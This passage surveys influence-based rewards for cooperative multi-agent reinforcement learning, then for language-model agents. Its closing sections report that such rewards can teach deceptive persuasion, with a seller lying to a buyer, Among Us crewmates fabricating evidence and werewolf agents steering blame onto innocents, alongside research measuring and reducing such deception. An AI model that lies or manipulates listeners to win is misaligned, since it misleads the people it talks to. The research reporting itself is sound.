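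In Push-Box, two agents must push a heavy box to a wall, and it moves only if they push in the same direction at the same time. EITI and EDTI did much better than the other methods, which received almost no reward. This is probably because each agent's push determines whether the other moves, so the agents received intrinsic reward long before the box reached the wall.

In a third task, Island, agents can collect nine treasures worth 10 points each or attack a beast worth 300. The beast can kill a lone agent, and collecting treasure efficiently means spreading out, so agents trained with most methods settle for treasure. Agents trained with EITI and EDTI learned to catch the beast, and these two methods also did best in a larger version with four agents.

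Wang and colleagues plotted these results against the number of training updates, so the plots don't show how much experience the methods need. Liu and colleagues ran the published code and found that each update uses 512 steps from each of 32 parallel games. The 9,000 updates shown for Pass therefore amount to about 147 million steps. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, that each method needed to succeed 80% of the time in their tests.

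| Task | EITI | EDTI | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 384 | 381 | 2.4 |
| Secret Room | 448 | 382 | 2.4 |
| Push-Box | 307 | 160 | 2.3 |

The last column shows results for Liu and colleagues' own method, in which all agents try to reach the same rarely seen state. It looks for these states in a few variables at a time, such as the position of the box. It was 70 to 190 times faster, but not only because of the shared goals. Jiang and colleagues attribute its speed to reusing old experience, storing values in a table and seeing the whole state. Still, the method solved the tasks that Wang and colleagues had used to show that influence helps, and it did so without any reward for influence.

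Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, also compared these rewards with their own method. After 20,000 updates, agents in Secret Room succeeded 46% of the time with EITI, 34% with EDTI and 25% with the influence reward. EITI did better than EDTI even though the task was meant to show the benefit of filtering, and Liu and colleagues had found EDTI faster there. In Push-Box, EDTI averaged 136 points out of a possible 1,000, the influence reward 87 and EITI 75, with large differences between runs. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether rewarding transitions works better than rewarding choices, and on whether the filter helps.

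### Leading others to something new

Another approach is to reward an agent directly for what its teammates discover. In *MIR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) add a reward for novelty in teammates' observations. On the largest map of one door-and-switch task, this raised the average best score from 0.44 to 1.25, out of a maximum of just under 2, but on a small map with three agents it lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.60. The reward does not depend on whether the agent contributed to the discovery, so an agent can also earn it while a teammate explores alone.

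Jiang and colleagues include such a check. Their influencer receives

z · log [ p(a | o, z) / p(a | o) ]

where o is its observation, a is its action, and z is the total novelty that the other agent goes on to find, with later novelty counting for less. The logarithm is near zero if the action had no connection with the discovery. Multiplying by z makes influence worth more when it leads to larger discoveries.

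They illustrate this with two situations in which the influencer has two actions and the other agent finds novelty of 1, 5 or 9. The actions usually lead to 5 and 1 in the first situation, and to 5 and 9 in the second. If both actions are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.310 nats in both situations, but the weighted version is 0.93 in the first and 2.17 in the second. In all three door tasks, the product worked better than either the logarithm or z alone. This supports the idea behind EDTI that influence should count for more when it leads somewhere valuable.

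### PIMAEX

*PIMAEX* rewards agents for influencing others through messages. The general formula for the reward of agent j has three terms for every other agent k:

reward = Σ { w₁ · PI + w₂ · PI · r_k + w₃ · VI }

PI is policy influence, the influence reward for j's message. In the second term, r_k combines k's extrinsic reward with its curiosity reward, so j gains when its message leads k to something new. VI is value influence, the return k expects after receiving the message minus the return it would expect on average after other messages. VI is closest to the value of interaction, but a message cannot change what k's actions can achieve, as opening a door can. All three terms depend on changing how k sees its situation or what it does.

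The test environment, Consume/Explore, is a social dilemma with four agents. Each agent has its own production line, which at first delivers one item every ten steps. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each item it consumes. It can instead explore, which brings no immediate reward but helps raise production for everyone, including agents that only consume. Each increase takes 2,000 successful explore actions, and an episode lasts 5,000 steps. An explore action is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time.

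Agents trained on extrinsic reward alone got worse during training. Agents with a curiosity reward did better, and adding any one of the three influence terms improved the group's return further. The second term gave the highest return and the most consistent behaviour. Under this term, the agents again divided the labour unequally, with two doing most of the exploring while the other two mainly consumed.

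But the agents with the first term, which does not depend on what others discover, explored most. The paper concludes that an agent's own curiosity, perhaps combined with a plain influence reward, may be enough. The second term's higher return therefore came from balancing exploring and consuming better, not from exploring more. These results come from one small task with three seeds per method, and the paper did not test the three terms together.

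### Focusing influence on one target

Agents can have plenty of influence and still fail because they use it on different things. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) shows this with two agents and two heavy boxes. The team earns 100 points if either box reaches a wall, but a box hardly moves unless both agents push it. If the agents keep changing boxes, neither box gets far.

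Their focusing influence mechanism (FIM) divides the state into separate variables, such as the horizontal position of one box. For each variable d, it measures how much the agents' actions changed it, compared with what would have happened if one of them had acted at random:

Infᵈ = Σᵢ { change in d − average change in d if agent i acts at random }

A learned model of the environment predicts both changes. Suppose a box moves one cell only if both agents push it to the right, and an agent acting randomly pushes right a quarter of the time. When both push, the box moves one cell, but if one of them acted randomly it would move 0.25 cells on average. Each agent therefore contributes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and their total influence on the box's position is 1.5.

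The mechanism also keeps a fading total of past influence on each variable, called an eligibility trace. The trace is γ times its previous value plus the new influence. Every agent then receives

FIM reward = Σ_d w_d · Infᵈ · max(previous trace of d, 1)

If the agents keep pushing the same box and γ is 0.99, the reward before weighting is 1.5 on the first step, 2.25 on the second and 4.48 on the third. If they then switch to the other box, the reward drops back to 1.5, which gives them a reason to finish pushing one box before starting on the other.

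The weight w_d is larger for variables whose changes have low entropy, after adjusting for how far each variable usually moves. The boxes get a high weight because they rarely move, while the agents' own positions change constantly and get a low one. Like EDTI, FIM is meant to filter out influence that does not matter, but it filters by rarity instead of value. A rare change can be useless, and the formula counts the size of a change but not its direction, so any preference for useful changes must come from the team's extrinsic reward.

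Only the full method succeeded in the two-box task. Agents with the trace but not the weights spread their influence over too many variables, including their own positions, while agents with only the weights did not stay with one box. An earlier method, whose designers chose to reward influence on the boxes' positions, also failed, so specifying what to influence was not enough.

Park and colleagues then tested FIM in five combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, three more with randomized units, and eight football scenarios, with rewards only for the final outcome. FIM had the highest success rates overall. One of its largest gains came in a battle between three allied units and five stronger enemies, where agents learned to lure enemies in and concentrate their fire on one at a time. No method in Liu and colleagues' tests, including their own, had won that battle without intermediate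 rewards. However, Park and colleagues tuned FIM on these benchmarks and ran its competitors from published code. They also did not compare FIM with EITI, EDTI or the influence reward, so the results do not show whether FIM improves on them.

### What the methods must know

The methods differ in the information they need during training.

| Method | What the influencer must affect | What training requires |
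|---|---|---|
| Influence reward with a model of other agents | Another agent's next action | The others' actions |
| EITI | Another agent's next state | The others' states and actions |
| EDTI | Another agent's next state or reward | The same, plus the others' curiosity rewards and expected returns |
| PIMAEX | Another agent's response to a message | The others' responses to alternative messages, and their rewards or expected returns for two of the terms |
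| Jiang and colleagues' method | The novelty another agent finds | One number from each agent at every step |
| FIM | Any variable in the state | The full state and everyone's actions |

Estimation can be hard even with more information, because EITI and EDTI must estimate how likely each next state is for every combination of both agents' states and actions. Counting these cases in Pass took a table of 100 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes, for each agent. A small neural network needed only about 0.6 megabytes, but its estimates were noisier and learning took slightly longer. The method of Jiang and colleagues avoids sharing states and actions, but every agent must be able to send its novelty to every other agent.

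### When agents do not affect each other

If two agents search separate buildings, neither can change where the other ends up. EITI then gives no reward, and EDTI gives only the other agent's curiosity reward, which the influencer cannot affect. The agents may still influence each other's choices, for instance through messages, but no discovery depends on one agent making the other's next step possible.

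Most tasks lie between this case and Pass, so the best weight on influence varies. In one StarCraft battle that Jiang and colleagues tested, three marines face three others, and each can shoot regardless of what its teammates do. Agents with only their own curiosity learned to win every time in three of eight runs. In another battle, two marines have to take turns luring and shooting a stronger enemy, and the same agents learned nothing. Jiang and colleagues set the weight on influence to 0.005 in the first battle and 1 in the second, which is 200 times as high. In the door tasks, a weight of 0.01 worked much better than 0.1 or 0.001. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) also criticizes added rewards in this area because they are often brittle to tune.

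Rewarding agents too heavily for their teammates' novelty can waste effort, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may also lower performance in hard tasks that need no collaboration. Even agents that cannot affect each other may waste time searching the same places. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses this by rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the group's joint exploration.

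## Rewarding only the influence that helps the team

An agent can greatly change a teammate's course and leave the team worse off. Yu and colleagues give the example of predators that must catch prey together. One predator steps aside, which brings it no closer to the prey but lets a teammate reach a better position a few steps later. Another cuts across a teammate's route and spoils the team's chance of a capture. The second predator has the larger immediate effect, so a reward that measures only the size of the influence favours it.

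An early method, the value of interaction, used the influenced agent's expected return to filter out useless influence. PMIC, SCIC, MAGIC and CARGO, which are later methods for teams, all rely on the team's reward to keep influence useful.

### Coordinating on the wrong target

In *PMIC*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) use a game called Wildlife Rescue to show the problem. Two agents each go after a tiger, a deer or a cat, and the team's reward depends on the pair of choices.

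| | Other agent: tiger | Other agent: deer | Other agent: cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Deer | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Cat | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents rescue the deer, neither can raise the reward by switching alone. The reward falls from 7 to −30 if one of them tries the tiger, and to 6 if one tries the cat. If both agents rescue the cat, they can raise the reward by switching one at a time, but they end up both rescuing the deer.

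Maximizing mutual information does not help the agents find the best joint choice. Suppose two agents always rescue the same animal, the deer half the time and the cat the other half. The mutual information between their choices is 1 bit, and their average reward is 6. If they always rescue the tiger, they earn 11, but the mutual information is zero because neither choice varies. In tests with ten seeds, two methods that maximize mutual information settled on the deer or the cat more often than PMIC (Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration) did. Li and colleagues also found that, when rewards are sparse, adding mutual information maximization to a standard algorithm can make it perform worse.

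### PMIC: sorting episodes by their return

PMIC raises the mutual information between the state of the whole game and all the agents' joint action in episodes that went well, and lowers it in episodes that went badly. This mutual information is high when the team acts differently in different states but predictably in each. Measuring it takes one calculation for the whole team, however many agents there are. But it doesn't measure one agent's influence on another, so a team whose members ignored each other could still score highly.

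The training program keeps two stores of episodes. An episode goes into the good store if its return beats both the average of recent episodes and the worst episode already in that store. Otherwise it goes into the bad store. One network learns from the good store and gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and another learns from the bad store and gives an upper bound. At each step the team receives

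PMIC reward = α · (estimate from good episodes) − β · (estimate from bad episodes)

The standard for a good episode rises as the team improves. Rescuing the deer counts as good at first, but once the team rescues the tiger often enough, episodes with the deer go into the bad store.

Li and colleagues tested the two halves separately in Wildlife Rescue. When they trained the first network only on episodes in which both agents rescued the tiger, a new team quickly learned to do the same. With cat episodes instead, the new team settled on the cat. Raising mutual information therefore reinforces whatever behaviour is in the store, so the method depends on how episodes are sorted. In the other test, they began lowering the mutual information of a team's behaviour after it had settled on a poor target, and the team's return gradually rose. The good store can't contain a tiger rescue until the team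 has achieved one, so the team still has to find the best behaviour by exploring.

Sorting whole episodes is also crude, since a team may win despite one agent's mistake. For this reason, Li and colleagues sorted 50-step segments instead in their simulated robot tasks. Yu and colleagues also criticize sorting whole episodes. In their StarCraft tests, PMIC won 69.4% of battles on average, while MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralized critic and no influence reward, won 73.3%. That comparison may be unfair to PMIC, because Li and colleagues stress that α and β strongly affect its results. They chose both separately for each task, while Yu and colleagues did no tuning for individual maps.

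### SCIC: being where one's actions matter

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that agents can affect each other only in some situations. A robot directly in another's path can make a large difference to where the other goes next, and a robot on the far side of the room can make none. Their method, SCIC, rewards an agent for getting into situations of the first kind:

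SCIC reward = α · Σ I(A₁; S₂′ | s₁)

Here s₁ is the influencer's current state, A₁ is its action and S₂′ is the influencee's next state. The sum is over all other agents. A learned model predicts the influencee's next state for each action. The calculation treats all of the influencer's actions as equally likely, regardless of its policy.

This makes SCIC close to transfer empowerment. A robot in a doorway that can either block another robot or let it through earns 1 bit, whether it always blocks the other or always lets it through. The formula does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones, although Du and colleagues describe SCIC as leading agents to states where they can affect others positively. Only the team's reward, which SCIC adds to the influence term, discourages the robot from blocking the doorway.

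In three kinds of simple movement tasks, such as chasing prey or spreading out over landmarks, SCIC generally did better than PMIC, MADDPG without added reward, and the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. It did clearly worse when it drew actions from stored experience instead of drawing them with equal probability. Stored experience comes from many earlier policies, so the estimate then reflects a mixture of their behavior.

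SCIC did worse than MAPPO when Teng and colleagues trained automated cars to merge onto a busy road. In medium traffic, cars trained with SCIC merged successfully in 20% of episodes, and those trained with MAPPO in 48%. In heavy traffic, both succeeded in 12% of episodes, but SCIC crashed in 39% and MAPPO in 11%. One possible reason is that cars affect each other most when they are close together, so rewarding the ability to affect others may encourage them to drive too close.

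### MAGIC: comparing futures

MAGIC (Multi-step Advantage-Gated Interventional Causal MARL) calculates how much an agent's action changes its teammates' next few steps, then reduces the reward for that influence if the action was bad for the team. Yu and colleagues train the agents centrally, and the agents then act without these calculations.

The calculation starts from one recorded step and builds several versions of what follows, called branches. The factual branch begins with the action the influencer took. Each of the 64 counterfactual branches replaces that action with another the influencer could have taken, and keeps the state and the other agents' actions the same.

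A learned forward model then simulates every branch for three steps. The model is a network trained on real game steps to predict the next state of the whole game from the current state and everyone's actions. After the first step, all agents in a branch use their current policies to choose actions based on the predicted state. A teammate can therefore react to what the influencer did, and others can react to that teammate.

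Next, the program compares where each teammate ends up. It describes a teammate by features such as position, speed and health, and measures the distance between the factual branch and each counterfactual one:

effect score = average over steps, teammates and alternatives of ‖ teammate's factual features − teammate's counterfactual features ‖

Suppose that moving aside makes no difference to a teammate after one step, a difference of 1 after two steps and a difference of 2 after three. The score is 1, while a method that measures only the first step would give zero. The program rescales the score by its usual spread and caps it at 5.

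The gate depends on the team's advantage, which is how much better the step turned out than the team could expect:

team advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the team's reward, and V(s) and V(s′) are its expected returns before and after the step. V comes from a network trained only on extrinsic reward, so the influence reward cannot make a bad step look good. The program measures the advantage in standard deviations from its recent average, A, and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

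gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−A))

MAGIC reward = 0.05 · gate · effect score

A step one standard deviation above average has a gate of 0.73, and a step one standard deviation below has a gate of 0.27. The gate therefore reduces the reward for harmful influence but never makes it negative. The influencer earns 0.067 for a harmful effect with a score of 5 on the worse step, but only 0.037 for a helpful effect with a score of 1 on the better step. The added reward is larger for the harmful action, although the team's own reward still counts against it.

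All agents also share one gate at each step, so if one agent blunders and another makes up for it, the gate is high for both. Yu and colleagues tried a separate gate for each agent, which compares the team's expected return after the agent's actual action with the average after its alternatives. This did slightly worse than the shared gate, but the differences were within the usual variation between seeds, and both did better than no gate.

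Yu and colleagues prove that the added reward cannot change which policy is best if that policy beats every other by a large enough margin. With five agents and the paper's settings for the movement tasks, the required margin is 25 points of discounted return. This condition is hard to meet, since a very small change to a policy usually changes its return very little. The proof bounds how much worse MAGIC can make a team's policy, but it does not show that MAGIC leaves the best policy unchanged in these tasks.

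### What the gate and the longer view added

The table shows the average win rate on six StarCraft maps and the final return in a task where five predators chase prey. Each figure is an average over five seeds. The first row uses MAPPO for StarCraft and MADDPG for the chase.

| Method | StarCraft win rate | Return in the chase |
|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 73.3% | 34.1 |
| Influence reward | – | 42.9 |
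| PMIC | 69.4% | 44.6 |
| SCIC | 78.1% | 45.4 |
| MAGIC | 86.0% | 57.6 |

MAGIC's largest gains over SCIC came on maps where coordination is hard. On one with randomized units, it won 66.5% of battles, compared with 52.4% for SCIC. MAGIC took about 10% longer to train than SCIC.

Yu and colleagues then removed the gate or shortened the view to a single step. The StarCraft figures here are averages over three of the six maps.

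| Version | StarCraft win rate | Return in the chase |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 88.8% | 57.6 |
| Without the gate | 84.4% | 47.3 |
| One step, with the gate | 82.5% | 41.8 |
| No influence reward | 75.6% | 34.1 |

Looking further ahead helped more than the gate, but both helped. Without the gate, MAGIC kept two-thirds of its StarCraft gain over MAPPO, so harmful influence seems to be a smaller problem on these maps than the predator example suggests. This is probably because all agents share the team's reward, so an agent that harms the team also lowers its own reward.

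The gate mattered most when the effect scores were unreliable. Yu and colleagues added random disturbances to every agent's movement in the chase. Under the strongest disturbance, MAGIC scored 22.8 with the gate and 14.2 without it, while MADDPG scored 21.4.

### When the forward model fails

Looking further ahead helps only while the model's predictions are accurate. Yu and colleagues scored how well the model could tell actions with large effects from actions with small ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

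| Steps ahead | Telling large effects from small | StarCraft win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

At ten steps, the model's predictions were unreliable because each one started from the previous one, so errors built up. The team won 75.6% of the time, less often than MAPPO did without any influence reward. Deliberately damaging the model had a similar effect. On one map, adding enough noise reduced the win rate at three steps from 95.6% to 82.4%, below MAPPO's 90.5%.

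The best number of steps also depends on the task. When Yu and colleagues delayed the rewards on one map by four steps, looking eight steps ahead worked best. Eight was also the best setting they tried with a delay of twelve steps. Agents using it won 39.5% of battles, against 12.4% for MAPPO, even though the model scored only 0.55 at telling effects apart. So a poor score is a warning, but it doesn't always mean that looking fewer steps ahead would work better.

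### CARGO: influence with a sign

CARGO goes further than MAGIC by penalizing the influencer for harmful influence. Teng and colleagues multiply two quantities for each pair of cars. The first is a version of pointwise mutual information that weights all the influencer's possible actions equally, so it is negative if the influencer made the influencee's next action less likely. The second is the value of that next action to the team, compared with the average value of what the influencee might have done. The product is positive when the influencer encouraged a good action or discouraged a bad one, and negative when it did the opposite.

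In the earlier worked example, the influencer moves, so the influencee goes left with probability 0.9 instead of an average of 0.5. Suppose left is worth 10 points more to the team than right. The influencee's average choice is 1 point worse than left and 9 points better than right. If the influencee goes left, the influencer gets a reward of 0.588 · 1 = 0.588. If it goes right, the influencer gets (−1.609) · (−9) = 14.5, because it had made that mistake less likely. The average reward is about 2.0. If left were worth 10 points less than right, both rewards would change sign and the average would be −2.0. So the reward has the right sign on average, but it is noisy, and it is largest when the influencee makes the mistake anyway.

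Teng and colleagues tested CARGO in a simulator where automated cars and simulated human drivers share a road that other cars join from a ramp. An episode counts as a success if every car on the ramp merges and no cars collide. For each measure, the table compares CARGO with the best of seven other methods, which is not always the same one.

| Traffic | Success, CARGO | Success, best other | Crashes, CARGO | Crashes, best other |
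|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | 83.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 50.7% | 48.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| High | 31.0% | 18.7% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

In heavy traffic, 64% of CARGO's episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge, so it often avoided crashes without getting every car onto the road.

The clearest evidence for multiplying influence by value comes from medium traffic. Cars succeeded in 50.7% of episodes when the product was the added reward, compared with 41.3% with no added reward, 34.7% with influence alone, and 16.7% with value alone. Rewarding influence regardless of whether it helped was therefore worse than not rewarding it, unlike in StarCraft.

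These results depend on both the added reward and CARGO's separate safety system, which limits how each update can change the cars' policies. In heavy traffic, neither worked well without the other. Cars with the added reward but no safety system succeeded in 11.0% of episodes, about the same as MAPPO's 12.3%, and CARGO without the added reward succeeded in only 2.3%.

### Whose gain should count

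All four methods assume that the team has one reward, or that the training program can add up everyone's rewards. PMIC sorts episodes by the team's return, SCIC relies on the team's reward to discourage harm, MAGIC's gate uses the team's advantage, and CARGO values each action by the sum of the automated cars' rewards. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent has its own reward, so a designer who wanted a gate would have to decide whose gain it should depend on.

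Influence could be judged by the influencer's gain, the influencee's gain or the sum of the two. With a shared reward the choice doesn't matter, because both agents gain or lose the same amount. When interests conflict, any one of these measures can be positive while another is negative. The table gives made-up examples of how each agent's return changes, compared with what it would have been if the influencer had left the other agent alone. In every example the influencer changes the influencee's behaviour equally strongly, so the basic influence reward is the same.

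| What the influencer gets the other agent to do | Influencer's gain | Influencee's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the river instead of eating | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Leave a good patch to the influencer | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Eat apples the influencer was about to take | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Take the last apple in a shared patch | −3 | +1 | −2 |

A gate based on the influencer's gain would reward the first two cases, including the one where the influencee loses more than the influencer gains. It would also add little, because the influencer's extrinsic reward already favours actions that benefit the influencer.

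Rewarding influence only when the influencee gains would exclude driving an agent from its patch. But it would also exclude getting an agent to clean the river, which a group in Cleanup needs most, and it would reward leading an agent to the last apple. *PIMAEX* comes closest to this rule, since it has a term that multiplies influence by the influencee's reward.

The sum favours cleaning the river and sharing apples, so it is the best of the three for the collective return. But it lets one agent lose whenever another gains more, and could support the unequal division of labour seen in Cleanup. It also requires the agents' rewards to be in comparable units. A stricter gate that required both agents to gain would reject all four cases in the table, including the two that raise the total.

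Whichever gain the designer picks, the gate doesn't account for effects on anyone whose reward is left out of the calculation. The simulated human drivers in CARGO's tests have no reward of their own, so if an automated car's merge makes a human driver brake, the team's reward falls only if an automated car is worse off as a result. In their one task with opponents, Yu and colleagues also counted only the cooperating team's return, so their results do not show how a gate works between agents with different goals.

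## Influence rewards for agents that use natural language

In Cleanup, a speaker chose among nine symbols, so the training program could try each one on the listener and average the results. A language model's message can be any text, so no program can try every alternative. Methods for language models therefore use a simpler comparison, usually measuring how the listener's response changes when the program deletes the message, or how the listener's belief changes once the message arrives.

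The response is in one way easier to measure when the listener is a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program with access to those probabilities can ask the listener a question, such as which player it suspects, and read off how likely each answer is. The program can ask in a copy of the conversation and then delete the copy, so the question doesn't affect what the listener says later. This method can't be used when the listener is a person.

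The rewards also differ in what they measure. A speaker may earn a reward for changing what a listener says or believes, for moving the listener's belief closer to the truth, or for getting the listener to agree.

### One conversation scored three ways

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Suppose the buyer wants a garage and the house doesn't have one. The seller claims that it does, then admits under questioning that it doesn't, and then urges the buyer to visit anyway. The probabilities in the table are made up.

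| What the seller does | Buyer's belief in a garage | Chance of coming | Size of the change in belief | Movement towards the truth | Movement towards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a garage | 40% → 90% | 50% → 80% | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| Admits there is none | 90% → 5% | 80% → 30% | 0.85 | +0.85 | −0.50 |
| Urges the buyer to come | 5% → 5% | 30% → 60% | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Whole conversation | 40% → 5% | 50% → 60% | 1.35 | +0.35 | +0.10 |

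A seller rewarded for the size of the change in the buyer's beliefs would earn more by repeatedly lying and confessing. A seller rewarded for the buyer's agreement would lie, apply pressure and never confess. Rewarding movement towards the truth discourages the seller from leaving the buyer with a false belief, but a lie that the seller later corrects doesn't reduce the total reward for the conversation.

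Abdulhai and colleagues compared several measures with the ratings of 20 people who judged how deceptive 60 dialogues were. How far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth correlated most strongly with the ratings, at 0.79, followed by the size of the change in belief, at 0.74. Measures applied to each statement separately had correlations of 0.58 to 0.67.

A listener can be swayed by bad arguments as well as good ones. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o initially answered 56% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Three rounds of persuasion towards the right answers raised this to 94%, and three rounds towards wrong answers lowered it to 27%. An agent rewarded only for changing the listener's answers could therefore earn the reward by persuading it in either direction.

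### Lazy agents in reasoning teams

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, reward influence on the next message to keep both agents in a pair contributing. One agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem, and the other carries out the steps. They take turns, and both are the same language model with different instructions. Under an earlier training method, ReMA, which rewards the pair only for the final answer, the second agent became lazy, returning blank replies or repeating the plan, and the planner did almost all the reasoning.

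Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one agent's message and calculating the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the second agent had much less influence than the planner, and accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

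They trace the problem to a formula that divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. If one correct attempt takes two turns and another takes four, each turn counts for a half in the first and a quarter in the second. The model therefore learns more from the short attempt, and attempts with a lazy agent tend to be short. The paper adds that the formula also favours short attempts when both fail, but by the same arithmetic it would penalize short failures more than long ones.

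Zhang and colleagues removed this division and added an influence score:

influence = log p(next message | full history) − log p(next message | history without this message)

A message that doubles the probability of the reply it received scores 0.693. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give influential messages negative scores.)

A message's score from a single attempt is unreliable because it reflects one wording and one continuation. The program therefore averages scores, an idea borrowed from the Shapley value, which in cooperative game theory credits a player with its average contribution to all the groups it could join. Because generating many continuations of every message would take too long during training, the program groups messages that express similar ideas across the attempts it already has and gives each message its group's average score. If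 messages from three attempts propose the same equation in different words and score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, each receives 0.5.

This score does not depend on whether the next message is correct, so a misleading step can score as highly as a useful one. Only the reward for the final answer discourages misleading steps. The second agent could also discard its earlier replies and start again, and it earned a reward if restarting made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

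The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Training | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, full method | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on four of the benchmarks, using the smaller model. The full method averaged 50.0%. Without the influence score it averaged 43.6%, less than the single agent's 46.2%, so adding the second agent raised the average only when training included the score. Restoring the division by turns gave 45.0%, and removing restarts gave 47.2%. Some of these differences are based on few problems. One benchmark has only 30, so its rise from 13.3% to 20.0% with the influence score represents two more correct answers.

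### Rewarding movement towards the truth

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) rewards influence only through its effect on whether answers are correct. Several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A verifier, a separate model trained to estimate whether an answer is right, scores every answer. Each agent's reward combines its own score with the average score of all the agents' later answers, so an agent that misleads the others lowers its own reward.

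Training seems to have taught the agents to use one another's answers as well as to answer one kind of question. After training on a language task, three agents raised their accuracy on school mathematics problems from 67.7% in the first round to 72.0% in the third, while untrained models fell to 64.0%. Park and colleagues also tried a bonus for agents whose correct answers persuaded a mistaken majority, but it made almost no difference. A bonus for wrong answers that helped the majority find the right one worked slightly better.

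A more direct approach rewards the change in listeners' beliefs. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a set of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, every living player speaks twice, then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing their tasks.

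Between messages, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and reads the probability it gives to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities:

speaking reward = Σ p(true imposter) after the message − Σ p(true imposter) before it

If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before a message, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 after it, the speaker's reward is 0.8, the increase in the sum. A message that shifted their suspicion to an innocent player would earn a negative reward. The sum includes the speaker's own belief but not the imposter's. Imposters train on the same quantity with the sign reversed.

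The reward therefore depends on whether the listeners reach a true conclusion, not on whether the message is true. Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates often made up evidence to get the right player ejected. The method also requires the right answer during training, which is available in a game but not in many real conversations.

Untrained models won fewer than 20% of games. Agents trained with the full method won twice as often as agents trained by standard reinforcement learning, but most of that gain came from a separate loss that trains crewmates to identify the imposter from what they see and hear. The speaking reward added relatively little. Against imposters trained specifically to beat them, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games.

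When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to win without communicating. They stayed silent and ejected whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

Rewarding only the final result is a poor substitute for rewarding influence. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewarded only for the result of Werewolf games reached an average reward of 0.88, where 1 means winning every game, but ended at 0.38. Agents learned to steer votes when the reward measured that effect directly, though success depended heavily on the exact reward and setting.

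In the house task, Abdulhai and colleagues trained the seller to leave the buyer with accurate beliefs. On their measure of how far the buyer's beliefs end up from the truth, the trained seller scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard model of the same size, but its success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Training on a filtered set of dialogues instead gave a distance of 0.25 and kept success at 0.52. Much of the improvement therefore did not require giving up persuasiveness.

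### Rewarding agreement

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, reward a player for getting the next player to say what it wants. A language model first writes three replies the speaker would like to hear and three it would not. Another model, whose parameters stay fixed, estimates how likely each reply is after the speaker's message:

reward = Σ log p(wanted reply) − Σ log p(unwanted reply)

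The formula does not account for truth. For example, a werewolf, who has to hide its role, may want a reply that accuses an innocent villager. The table shows win rates for the strongest earlier agent in each of three games, before and after a model trained on this reward rewrote the agent's messages.

| Game | Honest side | Hidden side |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 24.9% → 29.1% | 72.8% → 84.2% |
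| Avalon | 77.6% → 78.5% | 27.0% → 35.2% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 54.2% → 55.2% | 47.4% → 50.6% |

The hidden side gained more percentage points in every game. But with a simpler agent, the honest side gained more in both werewolf games, so the reward does not consistently favour deception. Training also made the messages longer.

Other methods measure agreement with a proposal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a speaker learns from how much it gains by persuading a listener whose network stays fixed. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward after every exchange. Its listener is a language model that plays a reluctant person, such as a patient who resists pressure. The program asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether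 the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal.

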